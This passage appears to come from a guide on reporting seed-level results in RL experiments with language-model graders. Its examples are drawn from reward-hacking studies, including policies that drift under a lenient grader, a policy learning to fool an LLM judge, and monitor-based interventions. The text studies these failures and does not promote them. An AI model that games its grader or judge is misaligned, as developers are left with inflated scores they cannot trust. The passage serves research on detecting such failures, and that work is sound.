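A comparison with few seeds should report the result for every seed, a failure rule fixed in advance, the failure rate in each arm with an exact interval, and the mean over all runs.

A table of individual results takes little space and shows at once which kind of effect the experiment found. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared an answer key written by a language model with an exact one, using each as the grader in six training runs:

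| Seed | Model-written key | Exact key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% | 91.2% | +21.8 points |
| 2 | 76.4% | 91.1% | +14.7 |
| 3 | 71.1% | 91.4% | +20.3 |
| 4 | 75.4% | 91.1% | +15.7 |
| 5 | 70.0% | 90.4% | +20.4 |
| 6 | 73.3% | 91.4% | +18.1 |

Every policy trained with the exact key beat every policy trained with the other key. The mean difference of 18.5 points is a fair summary because all six differences are fairly close to it. By contrast, the same kind of table for Singh and colleagues' experiment would show ten small differences and two very large ones.

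Patterson and colleagues recommend showing the median with a tolerance interval, a range meant to contain a stated share of runs, such as 90%. This shows instability better than a mean with a confidence interval, which describes only the average, but it needs many seeds. Without assuming a distribution, the range from the worst to the best of four runs has only a 5% chance of covering at least 90% of future runs. Raising that chance to 95% takes 46 runs.

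A rule for deciding which runs failed needs to specify a threshold and when it applies. When Singh and colleagues doubled the learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B, 14 of the 24 ordinary GRPO runs trained with the lenient grader showed drift at some evaluation, but only 5 showed it at the last one. The failure rate is therefore 58% if drift at any evaluation counts, or 21% if only the last evaluation does. Lyu and colleagues required one kind of grading error they tracked to rise by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row, so a single noisy evaluation is less likely to count as a failure.

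Some studies record when a run fails as well as whether it does. *SimHack* (2026) treats the time of failure as a distribution because repeated runs of one recipe can fail at different steps. If a run never fails, *SimHack* sets its failure time to the last training step. In one of Wang's four runs with one judge, the policy had not reached the halfway mark for fooling the judge by step 150. Applying *SimHack*'s rule gives a mean of 95 steps across the four runs. The true mean must be higher, because that run could only have reached the mark later. The rule does not affect the median, which is 89 steps.

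Excluding failed runs from the mean can change the conclusion. In one of Singh and colleagues' comparisons of ways to choose training prompts, the new method scored 0.1 points lower over 24 pairs under the strict evaluation, with an interval for the difference from −2.1 to +1.8. Without the one pair that contained a drifted run, it scored 0.8 points higher (0.3 to 1.3). They report results with and without drifted runs and label the results without them exploratory.

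### When the failure rate should be the primary outcome

The choice depends on what happens to a failed policy. If a team can detect the failure and train again, it loses only the compute used for the failed run. At a failure rate of q, the team needs 1/(1 − q) runs on average to get one good policy, or 1.2 runs at a rate of one in six and 2 at a rate of one half. It can then compare the scores of the successful runs and include the extra training in the compute each grader requires. This works only if the team has a reliable check for failure. With the lenient grader's scores alone, for instance, the team could not have detected that the policies trained with that grader had stopped boxing their answers.

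The failure rate should be the primary outcome if the team will train only once or might release a ruined policy without noticing. A grader that adds a point to most runs is a poor choice if it also ruins one in six. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses ten seeds per condition and includes the share of runs that failed under a stated rule as a main outcome.

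Counting failures makes sense when the runs fall into two clearly separate groups. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, no difference was between 7.6 and 54.6 points, so almost any threshold would have identified the same two seeds. When scores vary continuously, as in Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world experiment, the average score is the better primary outcome.
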